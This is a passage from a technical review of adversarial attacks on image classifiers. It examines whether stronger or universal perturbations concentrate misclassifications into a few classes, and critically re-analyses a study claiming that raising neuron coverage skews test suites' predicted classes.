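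The same paper reports the per-image entropy from the previous section, which measures uncertainty rather than class diversity, at three attack strengths. Averaged over the ten digits, it rises from 1.4 bits at ε = 0.05 to 2.5 at 0.1 and 3.0 at 0.2, close to the maximum of 3.3. Wei and colleagues report which classes the attacked images land in only for ε = 0.2, so their data cannot show whether class diversity changes with strength.

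Attacks do not make every model less certain. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) measured the same kind of entropy for CLIP on 16 datasets, and on most of them it was lower for attacked images than for clean ones. CLIP became more confident in its wrong answers, unlike the small MNIST network, which became less confident. We can't infer from either result how many different wrong answers there were.

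Ma and colleagues' comparison of clean and attacked images is a crude test of attack strength, with only two levels, ε = 0 and ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the share of errors within the same coarse label either stayed the same or fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, so errors were, if anything, slightly less confined to similar classes under attack. The paper lacks a reliable measurement at an intermediate strength. It reports CIFAR-100 accuracies for untargeted PGD at both 4/255 and 8/255, but the two sets of figures are identical to two decimal places for every ordinary single-network model. This looks like a copying error, because such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance when even an undefended model should do slightly better against half the perturbation.

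*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counted the pairs of original and target classes for which an attack succeeded when it could change one, three or five pixels. Allowing more pixels raised both the success rate and the number of target classes the attack could reach, which suggests that strength by itself does not narrow the options. This evidence is indirect, because an untargeted attack might use the extra freedom to send every input to one easy class, even if it could reach many others.

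The most direct recent measurement goes against the idea that concentration grows with strength. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that computes the change to each pixel from the pixels around it. They measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as distortion increases. The typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel is about 3% of the full range at a PSNR of 30 and 10% at a PSNR of 20.

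| Destination of successful attacks | Weaker distortion (PSNR 30) | Stronger distortion (PSNR 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class | window screen, 39.1% | swing, 20.1% |
| Second most common class | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Five most common classes together | 43.2% | 38.8% |

If the errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, each would receive 0.1% of them, so both distributions are highly concentrated. Photographs of all kinds were misclassified as window screens. But the largest class's share of the errors was only about half as large at the stronger distortion. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that a filter with a tight distortion limit has a harder task and ends up relying on a single class, while a looser limit gives it more freedom.

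Class diversity could have risen or fallen at the stronger distortion, even though the largest share fell, because the published figures cover only the top five classes and leave out more than half of the errors. Depending on how the remaining errors were distributed, the effective number of destination classes could be anywhere from 29 to 121 at the weaker distortion and from 22 to 217 at the stronger. The number of classes that appeared at least once would narrow these ranges, but the preprint has only the unfilled placeholders "X" and "Y" in its place. The preprint is evidently unfinished in other respects too, since its abstract gives success rates of 30% to 80% for 3×3 filters and its introduction gives 45% to 94%.

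The result is also limited evidence about FGSM and PGD, which compute a new perturbation for each image. Warnecke and Rieck passed all the images at a given strength through the same filter, which makes the attack more like a universal perturbation and probably makes the images more likely to land in the same wrong class. They also optimised a separate filter for each strength, and the two top-five lists have no class in common, so the comparison is between filters as much as between strengths. Another filter optimised at the same PSNR might have produced a different most common class, with a quite different share of the inputs. Still, the result is a counterexample to the claim that a stronger distortion always sends a larger share of inputs to the most common class.

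Comparing studies reveals little about the effect of strength. The PGD attack on MNIST had a larger ε and more steps than the FGSM attack, and its errors were more evenly spread across classes, but the two attacks were tested on different networks. Most of the photograph studies used only one strength. Most of the measurements date from 2017 to 2023 and concern small datasets or old architectures, and even the 2026 filter study used ResNet-50, a design about ten years old. Very few measurements from 2025 or 2026 vary ε on a current vision model and report the share of each predicted class.

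There is therefore little direct evidence for the general claim that class concentration grows with perturbation strength. This is a little surprising, because anyone who measures attack success at several values of ε already has the predicted labels. They would only need to publish the number of successes and a table of true against predicted classes for each value.

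## Why can strong perturbations send different inputs to the same class?

When an attack is weak, the wrong class the model predicts depends mostly on which one was already close, which varies between inputs. As the attack gets stronger, the prediction depends more on which class's score rises most per unit of change, and that can be the same class for every input. A model with two input values and three classes is enough to show this shift.

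### A model with three classes

The model has no bias terms, and its inputs can take any value. The weights are (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (−2, −2) for class 3, so the logits are

$$Z_1 = x_1, \qquad Z_2 = x_2, \qquad Z_3 = -2x_1 - 2x_2$$

Input A is (1, 0.6). Its logits are 1, 0.6 and −3.2, so the model predicts class 1. Input B is (0.6, 1), and the model predicts class 2. Suppose both predictions are correct.

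An attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, and the strongest attack is the one that puts a wrong class as far as possible ahead of the correct one. To favour class 2 on input A, the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, which gains 2ε on class 1. To favour class 3, the attacker lowers both coordinates. That takes ε from class 1 and adds 4ε to class 3, a gain of 5ε. The best achievable leads over class 1 are therefore

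$$\text{class 2: } -0.4 + 2\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{class 3: } -4.2 + 5\varepsilon$$

They are equal when 3ε = 3.8, so the strongest attack switches from class 2 to class 3 at ε ≈ 1.27. B is the mirror image of A and switches at the same strength.

| ε | Best lead for class 2 on A | Best lead for class 3 on A | A becomes | B becomes | Attack success | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
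| 0 | −0.4 | −4.2 | 1 (unchanged) | 2 (unchanged) | 0% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0 |

The attack succeeds on both inputs at both strengths, but of the two, only ε = 1.5 eliminates diversity. The attack can already move A to class 3 at ε = 0.84. Between 0.84 and 1.27, it could send both inputs there, but class 2 still has the larger lead on A.

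For any linear model, the best lead of class $k$ over the correct class $y$ is

$$Z_k(x) - Z_y(x) + \varepsilon\,\|w_k - w_y\|_1$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$ and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. The first part depends on the input, while the factor multiplying ε depends only on the model. As ε grows, the second part takes over, and inputs from class $y$ go to whichever class has weights furthest from $w_y$. Strength is not sufficient for a shared destination, though. If class 3 had weights of (−0.5, −0.5), classes 2 and 3 would both gain 2ε on A, and A would become a 2 at every strength above 0.2. Concentration also requires a class whose weights are unusually far from those of the others.

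### The search method matters too

FGSM at ε = 1.5 does not find the strongest attack. The model's probabilities for A are 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, and for a linear model the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors minus the weights of the correct class:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i F_i\, w_i - w_1 \approx (-0.42,\; 0.38)$$

FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, so it lowers $x_1$ by 1.5 and raises $x_2$ by 1.5. A moves to (−0.5, 2.1) and is now classified as 2, while B is now classified as 1. Class 3 hardly affects the gradient because its probability at the starting point is only 0.01.

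Repeating the step from A doesn't help either. Lowering one coordinate and raising the other by the same amount leaves the logit of class 3 at −3.2, so the search never reverses direction. PGD avoids this only when its random starting point lies where $2x_1 + 3x_2 < \ln 2$. With small steps, that is about 18% of starting points within the limit. Running PGD once per input on equal numbers of As and Bs would split the predictions about 41%, 41% and 18% over the three classes. Evenness would be 0.95, higher than before the attack. If the attacker ran PGD ten times per input and kept the result with the highest loss, 86% of the inputs would land in class 3 and evenness would be 0.46. Two testers using the same model and ε could therefore reach opposite conclusions about diversity if they ran PGD a different number of times per input.

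The loss function has a smaller effect. Measured by cross-entropy instead of the lead, the strongest attack switches at about 1.24.

### What changes when inputs share a perturbation

At ε = 0.5, the strongest attack changes A by (−0.5, 0.5) and B by (0.5, −0.5). At ε = 1.5, it changes both by (−1.5, −1.5), which is a universal perturbation, although the attack did not have to find one.

Suppose the attacker must use a single, universal perturbation for both inputs. This perturbation cannot swap their classes, because A becomes a 2 only if $x_2 - x_1$ rises by more than 0.4, and B becomes a 1 only if it falls by more than 0.4. Similar inequalities rule out sending one input to class 3 and the other to its neighbour. Any universal perturbation that fools both inputs therefore sends both to class 3, which is possible at any strength above 0.84. Between 0.84 and 1.27, such a perturbation removes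 class diversity, while the strongest separate attacks preserve it.

### Dominant labels

Real networks show this effect most clearly under universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016) built each perturbation by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest further change that would, then brought the total back within a size limit. With a limit of 10/255 (about 0.04) per pixel, these perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet validation images across six networks.

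Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for one of these networks, GoogLeNet, with an arrow from one class to another if most images of the first class received the second label after perturbation. The graph had separate pieces, and most arrows in each piece pointed to one label. They called these labels dominant, and nothing in the algorithm imposes them. They conjectured that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere, but they did not test this.

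*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Radji, 2022), a student reproduction with a smaller network and 20 classes, also found dominant labels. The perturbation changed 56% of labels. Images still tended to move to labels in their own category, such as from cat to dog, so the new label depended partly on the true class. Radji repeated the conjecture about large regions without testing it.

Ye and colleagues measured how dominant these labels are. Their method, FG-UAP, searches for a single perturbation that makes the features in a network's last hidden layer as unlike the original features as possible. The loss does not use class labels. The ImageNet results below are for five of the nine networks they tested, all at 10/255.

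| Network | Images whose label changed | Share of the most common label | Share of the top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| DeiT-S (a vision transformer) | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |

The comparison between AlexNet and VGG19 is the most useful for a tester. The perturbations changed the same proportion of labels on both networks, but the predictions covered at least ten effective classes on AlexNet and at most two on VGG19.

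These figures also allow a rough check of the conjecture about large regions. If a label dominates because its region is large, the same network should have the same dominant label however the perturbation is computed. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used a different loss on several of the same networks, and comparing the results suggests that the dominant label is not a fixed property of a network. On ResNet-152, both methods gave "theater curtain". But on VGG16, FG-UAP gave "brain coral", while *Dominant Patterns* got "sock" using ImageNet images to compute the perturbation and "church" using COCO, another photograph collection.

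The results of the targeted version of FG-UAP also fit the conjecture poorly. It sent 94% of images to "brain coral" on VGG16, but when it targeted each of ten other classes, it still sent between 73% and 84% of images to the target. Either many classes have large regions, or the size of a class's region matters less than the direction of the perturbation.

### Perturbations that outweigh the image

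Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offered a more specific explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They proposed that a universal perturbation contains features of its own and that the network treats the image as background noise. They gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, then measured how closely the logits for the sum correlated with those for each part.

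They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases the sum's logits correlated more strongly with that photograph's logits than with the other's. For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" on VGG19, the logits for the perturbed image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the correlation with the perturbation was still higher than with the image, but the difference was smaller.

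Perturbations that PGD computed for a single image gave the opposite result. The network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, and the image remained the stronger influence even though the network misclassified it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms features only when combined with its own image. Their main analysis uses a single photograph, with further examples in a supplement, so the correlations alone would be weak evidence.

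Other experiments support the explanation, at least for universal perturbations. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations computed from unrelated photographs worked almost as well as those computed from ImageNet, which makes sense if images serve only as background. White images and random noise worked less well, so the background matters to some extent. *Dominant Patterns* compared activations inside VGG19 for 10,000 images. With each layer, the perturbed image's activations became less like the original's and more like the perturbation's. The perturbation sent 93% of the images to "common iguana", but this is weaker evidence than the FG-UAP figures because the loss rewarded outputs that did not depend on the image.

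*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measured entropy at each layer of several networks and found that targeted universal perturbations lowered it significantly. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that dominant features make a network confident in its prediction at earlier layers. The drop is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but any perturbation that makes a network confident early would probably lower entropy too.

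*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the best reason not to extend this explanation to ordinary attacks. Park and colleagues perturbed images towards randomly chosen classes, labelled each image with its target, and trained new networks on the result, so that only the perturbations held useful information about the labels. Networks trained on single-image perturbations correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary test images from ten classes, compared with 23.2% for networks trained on universal perturbations. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images, and to 34.3% when it had to work on 16. The two kinds of perturbation evidently rely on largely different features. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while single-image perturbations dropped to chance after a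 shift of more than eight pixels.

Ye and colleagues offer another explanation for FG-UAP, based on neural collapse. Late in training, a network's last-layer features for images of the same class become nearly identical, so a perturbation that moves one image should move the whole class with it. Consistent with this, computing the perturbation from one image per class instead of 50 lowered the share of changed labels by less than one percentage point. But neural collapse only explains why images of the same class move together, not why the network classifies both perturbed goldfish and perturbed fire engines as brain corals.

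### Far from the training data

Two further explanations concern inputs that are very unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If someone multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on

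$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest entry in $Vx$ pulls further ahead as $\alpha$ grows, and its probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no region's $V$ has two identical rows.

The theorem guarantees one confident class per direction, but different directions can lead to different classes, so it does not predict class concentration when each image has its own perturbation. When all images share a perturbation δ, scaling it up enough sends them all to the same class for almost any δ, because the logits of $x + t\delta$ are roughly $tV\delta$ for large $t$, regardless of the image $x$. In the three-class model, the direction (−1, −1) gives logits of −1, −1 and 4, so a large enough shared perturbation in that direction sends every image to the third class.

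Ordinary testing cannot reach this limit because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues point out that images lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem does not directly apply to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score exceeds those of all the original classes far from the data. A network with this safeguard would give all sufficiently distant inputs the same label by design, so low evenness would not necessarily indicate a fault.

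Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs drifted towards a constant, rather than becoming more confident, as inputs became less like the training data. This happened on eight datasets, with changes such as rotation, noise and a switch from photographs to sketches. The constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training labels. They traced the drift to features that shrink as they pass through the layers, so that the output comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input.

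Inputs with similar outputs can still get different predicted classes. If ten classes are equally common in training, the constant is 10% for each, and small remaining differences determine the label. If one class makes up half the training data, the model will predict it almost every time. This mechanism should therefore concentrate predictions in one class mainly when the training set is unbalanced.

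Drift towards a constant also explains adversarial inputs poorly. Kang and colleagues report that FGSM examples on MNIST moved away from the constant, and that their features grew instead of shrinking. They suggest that the attack aligns the features with the network's weights. On Wei and colleagues' MNIST network, however, FGSM made the probabilities nearly equal. The drift may thus occur under some attacks on some networks, but a tester can't assume it will.

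### Pixel clipping

Clipping resets any pixel that an attack has pushed outside the range from 0 to 1. In the three-class model, this prevents concentration. When both coordinates are between 0 and 1, the logit of class 3 is at most 0 and the other two logits are at least 0, so the model cannot predict class 3. The strongest attack therefore continues to swap A and B however large ε becomes.

Clipping could also have the opposite effect. At ε = 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the strongest perturbed image depends only on the correct label, not on the original image. Something similar may happen at lower strengths on MNIST, where most pixels are black. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel can only stay at 0 or rise to 0.3, which makes the perturbed backgrounds of different digits more alike than they would be without clipping. It is unclear whether this affects the predicted classes,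 but a tester could find out by running the same attack with and without clipping.

### Which causes apply at ordinary strengths?

Common benchmark strengths are 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.3 for MNIST. The explanations differ in whether they can work there.

| Proposed cause | Needs a shared perturbation? | Needs a large ε? | Evidence at benchmark strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class gains most per unit of change | No | Yes, unless the starting gaps are small | None direct |
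| Dominant labels fill large regions | No | No | Untested; dominant labels vary with the method |
| The perturbation outweighs the image | Yes | No | Good, at 10/255 |
| Images of one class move together (neural collapse) | Yes | No | Partial, at 10/255 |
| One confident class far from the data | Yes, for all inputs to share the class | Yes | The theorem does not apply |
| Outputs drift to a constant | No | Usually | Conflicting results on MNIST |
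| Pixel clipping | No | Probably | Untested |

At small strengths, the best-supported cause of different inputs ending up in the same class therefore requires adding the same perturbation to every input, which FGSM and PGD do not normally do. The CLIP results in *X-Transfer Attacks* showed that even a shared perturbation does not always have this effect.

This does not explain why ordinary attacks on single images also sometimes favour a few wrong classes, as with the CIFAR-10 networks whose wrong labels were mostly "bird" or "cat". One possible reason is that separately computed perturbations share underlying patterns. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) collected the FGSM perturbations for the MNIST test images and found that most lay close to a small subspace, meaning that combinations of a few basic patterns could approximate them. Moosavi-Dezfooli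 and colleagues found a similar redundancy in the smallest perturbations that change the labels of ImageNet images. A random perturbation built from the 100 main patterns changed 38% of labels, compared with 10% for a completely random one of the same size.

Perturbations with the same pattern but opposite signs can send inputs to different classes, as they do for A and B at ε = 0.5 in the three-class model. For shared patterns to explain why many inputs end up in the same class, the perturbations for different images would also have to point in the same direction. A tester could check this by measuring the average cosine similarity between the perturbations at several values of ε and comparing it with the share of inputs that end up in the most common destination class.

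## Does pushing up neuron coverage skew the predicted classes?

Pushing up neuron coverage can skew the predicted classes in some cases, but the main study of the question does not show that it generally does. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that raises coverage to two standard attacks, and in one experiment on MNIST the network then classified 45% of the perturbed digits as 8. Across all their networks, however, test suites with higher coverage had predictions spread slightly more evenly across classes, if anything. Harel-Canada and colleagues also do not report how many digits the network would have classified as 8 under the same attack without the extra term.

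### A coverage term for PGD and CW

Earlier studies had found that ordinary attacks hardly change neuron coverage, so Harel-Canada and colleagues designed a penalty to add to them. With it, the CW attack minimises

$$\alpha \cdot L\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta)\,\|\,U\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary attack, where $L$ is the CW loss for the network $h$ and α sets the weight of $L$ relative to the size of the perturbation. In the third term, $\mathrm{out}_l$ is the activations in layer $l$, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far they are from $U$, in which every neuron in the layer is equally active. A large λ therefore favours inputs that activate many neurons to a similar degree. Because PGD maximises its loss, the penalty has to be subtracted when PGD is used.

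The attack never calculates coverage itself because one measurement took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack runs through thousands of steps. Harel-Canada gives this reason in a 2019 master's thesis, an earlier version of the study.

Evenly spread activations are only a rough substitute for high coverage, though. Before applying the threshold, the study rescales each layer so that its least active neuron is at 0 and its most active is at 1. Suppose a layer has four neurons, which account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its total activation. The penalty is 0.45, and one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.2. If the shares change to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the penalty falls to 0.11 and three neurons exceed the threshold. But shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% have an even lower penalty, 0.05, and only one neuron exceeds the threshold, because the other three are tied for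 least active and are all rescaled to 0.

In practice, the penalty usually raised coverage, but by very different amounts. These are the figures at a threshold of 0.2, with the rises given relative to the original coverage:

| Network | Data | Neurons | Original coverage | Average rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | MNIST | 478 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 61.7% |
| FCNet10 | MNIST | 3,206 | 16.8% | 54.7% | 98.9% |
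| Conv1DNet | MNIST | 35,410 | 12.7% | 8.8% | 45.3% |
| Conv2DNet | MNIST | 15,230 | 23.9% | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 532,490 | 26.9% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 563,210 | 12.9% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| DAVE2 | Driving | 82,669 | 13.3% | 4.4% | 30.6% |
| DAVE2-N | Driving | 82,669 | 14.7% | 26.8% | 59.3% |

DAVE2 and DAVE2-N predict steering angles from road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees so they could treat the networks like classifiers. On DAVE2, average coverage fell at the two higher thresholds, by 6% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.75. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.2 never rose by more than 15%, so the study provides little evidence about how a large rise would affect predictions on photographs.

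### The cost in attack success

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 class-balanced images each, using only untargeted attacks. They varied the network, the attack, its strength, λ and the layer that the penalty targeted.

Average attack success fell steadily as λ rose:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

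The drop is not inevitable, since about 23% of the suites had a success rate of 100%. But the penalty competes with the attack's own loss, and any unrelated objective with a large enough weight would probably reduce the attack's success. The drop is therefore weak evidence that high coverage itself makes errors harder to find. It also complicates the class diversity results, because a weaker attack leaves more of the original, evenly spread predictions unchanged.

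### What the 64 correlations show

For each network, attack and coverage threshold, Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated how a suite's coverage correlated with its attack success and with its evenness. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 correlations for each. For naturalness, they used two measures, the Inception Score and FID, on the four networks for photographs and driving, which also gives 64. They called a correlation weak up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7 and strong above that, and tested whether coverage had a strong positive correlation with each quality.

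| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A tester can't rely on coverage as a guide to any of these qualities. Results differed even between similar networks. FCNet5 and FCNet10 are both fully connected networks trained on MNIST, yet under CW at a threshold of 0.2, the correlation between coverage and evenness was 0.43 for one and −0.70 for the other.

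The abstract makes the stronger claim that higher coverage leads to "more biased prediction preferences". The lack of strong positive correlations does not establish this, and most of the individual results are in the opposite direction. Of the 64 correlations with evenness, 39 are positive, 20 are negative, one rounds to zero and four are undefined. The published count of 21 negatives presumably includes the one that rounds to zero. The three strong positive correlations come from three different networks, while the two strongest negative ones, −0.70 and −0.76, both come from FCNet10 under CW.

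Many of the negative correlations are also too small to distinguish from zero. The study has about 130 suites per network and attack on average, so a correlation must be beyond roughly ±0.17 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. By that rough standard, 26 positive and nine negative correlations remain. Even this threshold is too lenient for positive and negative correlations alike, because it treats the suites as independent when many differ only in λ or in the targeted layer.

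The averages are positive too. In the table below, the first two columns of results are the 2020 paper's averages over networks. The last two come from the thesis, in which Harel-Canada pooled all 1,623 suites from the six image classifiers and then calculated the correlation for each attack.

| Coverage threshold | CW, average | PGD, average | CW, pooled | PGD, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
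| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

On the study's own scale, seven of the eight averages are weak and one is moderate. The pooled CW results at the three higher thresholds fit the abstract better, but they are also weak and are hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0.2, FCNet5 starts with 61% coverage and Conv1DNet with 13%. If the attacks on FCNet5 happened to produce less even predictions than those on Conv1DNet, pooling the two would produce a negative correlation even if raising coverage had no effect on either.

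Harel-Canada was more cautious in the thesis than in the 2020 paper. The thesis describes the evenness results as the most favourable to coverage in the study. Of the 48 correlations, 65% were positive, but over half of those were weak and not statistically significant. The thesis also describes half of the plotted relationships under CW as flat, whereas the caption to the equivalent plot in the 2020 paper presents them as evidence that raising coverage creates bias.

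Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a similar analysis on test suites from two coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, using MNIST and the driving images. The only correlation strong enough to support any of their three hypotheses was a positive one between coverage and evenness, on DeepTest suites at a threshold of 0.5.

The evidence on naturalness is somewhat more consistent with the abstract. The average correlation between coverage and FID is positive for both attacks at every threshold, so suites with higher coverage tended to resemble the original images less. However, the paper's claim that FID "invariably" rises is too strong, because eight of the 32 correlations between coverage and FID are negative. More than half of the PGD results on naturalness were also not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute this to PGD's fixed limit on the perturbation, which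 leaves little variation in naturalness to measure. Calculating either score from only 100 images is a problem here too.

### Do some classes activate more neurons?

Harel-Canada and colleagues propose that raising coverage could skew predictions because classes differ in their baseline coverage, the share of neurons that unperturbed images of one class activate. An attack that seeks higher coverage could then push inputs towards the class with the highest baseline. In their example, a set of dog images has a coverage of 0.9 and an equally large set of car images has 0.6. They write that the perturbations would favour cars, but they evidently mean dogs, which have the higher coverage.

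They measured baselines on MNIST by taking 100 test images of each digit and calculating coverage at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At each threshold they ranked the digits, with rank 1 for the highest coverage, and then averaged the ranks:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 4.1 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 7.4 |

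The 8s therefore have the highest baseline and the 6s have the lowest. The ranks don't show how many more neurons the 8s activate than the 6s.

They took 300 images that Conv2DNet classified correctly, 30 of each digit, and perturbed them with the coverage term included. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34, and the model now classified 135 of the images (45%) as 8. Only 30 of the images were 8s, so it misclassified at least 105 of the other 270 as 8. The digits 6, 1 and 9, which have the lowest baselines, were among the least common predictions.

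The result fits the proposed mechanism, but baseline coverage differs somewhat from what the attack optimizes. A class's baseline counts every neuron that at least one of its 100 images activates, whereas the penalty is computed for one image at a time and rewards evenly spread activations within that image. If people write 8s in many different ways, the class could have a high baseline even though no single 8 activates many neurons.

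Measuring coverage over a whole suite would also give a tester some reason to keep several classes. Suppose each image of class A activates neurons 1 to 6, and each image of class B activates neurons 5 to 8. A suite of only As covers six neurons, however many images it contains, but adding a single B raises the total to eight. An attack that scores each image separately would still push the B towards A, because A activates more neurons. Any skew could therefore come from this particular penalty, and a method that maximised whole-suite coverage might not have it.

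Harel-Canada and colleagues' second argument does not depend on baselines. In a driving network where one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both gives full coverage. The tester could then stop without trying a vehicle alone, a sign alone or an empty road. The example shows that a narrow suite can have high coverage, but not that raising coverage makes a suite narrower.

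### Would the digits have become 8s anyway?

The paper reports no run of the same attack on the same 300 images with λ = 0. Without that control, the 45% could be due to the coverage term, the ordinary attack or both.

The ordinary attack may itself cause the skew. When Wei and colleagues used plain FGSM, with no coverage term, 73% of the misclassified MNIST images were labelled 8, 5 or 2. These three digits have the highest baseline coverage on Harel-Canada and colleagues' list. The digit with the lowest baseline, 6, received only about 1% of the FGSM errors. The match could be a coincidence, since the two studies used different networks. It could also mean that ordinary attacks, too, tend to produce errors in classes with high baseline coverage. In that case, baselines would help predict the wrong labels, but the coverage term would not be the cause of the skew.

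Zheng and colleagues' results with plain PGD do not fit this pattern, because 8 was not the most common wrong label for any digit. An ordinary attack does not always produce 8s, so the attack on Conv2DNet might have produced few at λ = 0. The 2020 paper's text does not specify whether the 300 images were perturbed with PGD or CW.

The thesis remarks that diversity fell and coverage rose as λ increased in this experiment, which is the closest thing to a control. This supports the proposed effect on one network, but Harel-Canada gives no figures for it at any value of λ, including 0. The experiment also seems to be an extreme case. In the main study, coverage on Conv2DNet rose by 9% on average and never by more than 36.5%, compared with about 40% here. It is unknown whether a typical rise of 9% would noticeably increase the number of 8s.

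### The evenness score of 0.26

Harel-Canada and colleagues report an evenness of 0.26 for the perturbed digits, which is too low for a suite with 45% of its predictions in one class. The lowest possible evenness for such a suite is 0.30. If that class, 8, is also the most common prediction, the minimum rises to 0.41, which occurs when two classes each have 45% of the predictions and a third has 10%.

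The thesis gives 0.7394 for what appears to be the same suite, with the same network, number of images, coverage and share of 8s. That score is possible and corresponds to about 5.5 effective classes, compared with 1.8 for a score of 0.26. Diversity did fall, but much less than the published figure implies.

The two scores add up to 1 after rounding, as they would if one measured evenness and the other unevenness. Neither text explains the difference, and the printed formulas do not resolve it. The 2020 formula lacks the minus sign that entropy needs, so it would give −0.74 for this suite. The thesis formula divides by one class's share of the maximum entropy instead of the total for all ten classes, so it would give 7.39.

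The error probably does not affect the correlations. For the six image classifiers, the 2020 paper gives the same correlations as the thesis, with the same signs, rounded to two decimal places. If Harel-Canada and colleagues had reversed the score for every suite between the two versions, all the signs would have changed.

### Correlation and causation

Harel-Canada and colleagues state that their result concerns a lack of correlation, not causation, and that they do not consider neuron coverage useless. They warn against using it as the sole objective when generating tests, and recommend pursuing naturalness and evenness as well. But they make stronger claims elsewhere in the paper. They write in the abstract that higher coverage "leads to" worse suites, and they refer to a harmful effect in the conclusion.

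The correlations cannot show whether raising coverage skews the predicted classes, because coverage varied for several reasons at once. A suite might have higher coverage because λ was larger, the penalty targeted a different layer or the attack was stronger. A stronger attack would tend to lower evenness by producing more errors, while a larger λ would tend to raise it by producing fewer. These effects could largely cancel out, leaving weak correlations even if the coverage term did pull the remaining errors towards a few classes.

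Since Harel-Canada and colleagues set λ themselves, they could have tested its effect directly by comparing suites that differed only in λ. They report average attack success for each value of λ but not average evenness. They published their code and data, so another researcher may be able to make the comparison without running new attacks.

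## What do coverage metrics respond to when inputs are perturbed?

When an attack perturbs a test suite, coverage metrics respond to which classes the suite contains, how far the network's activations move outside their usual range, and how many inputs there are. Neuron coverage falls when a suite loses classes, but only slightly if the suite is large. Some of its successors hardly respond to lost classes and rise steeply under attack, so a suite can score high on them whatever its class diversity.

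### Two digits in LeNet-5

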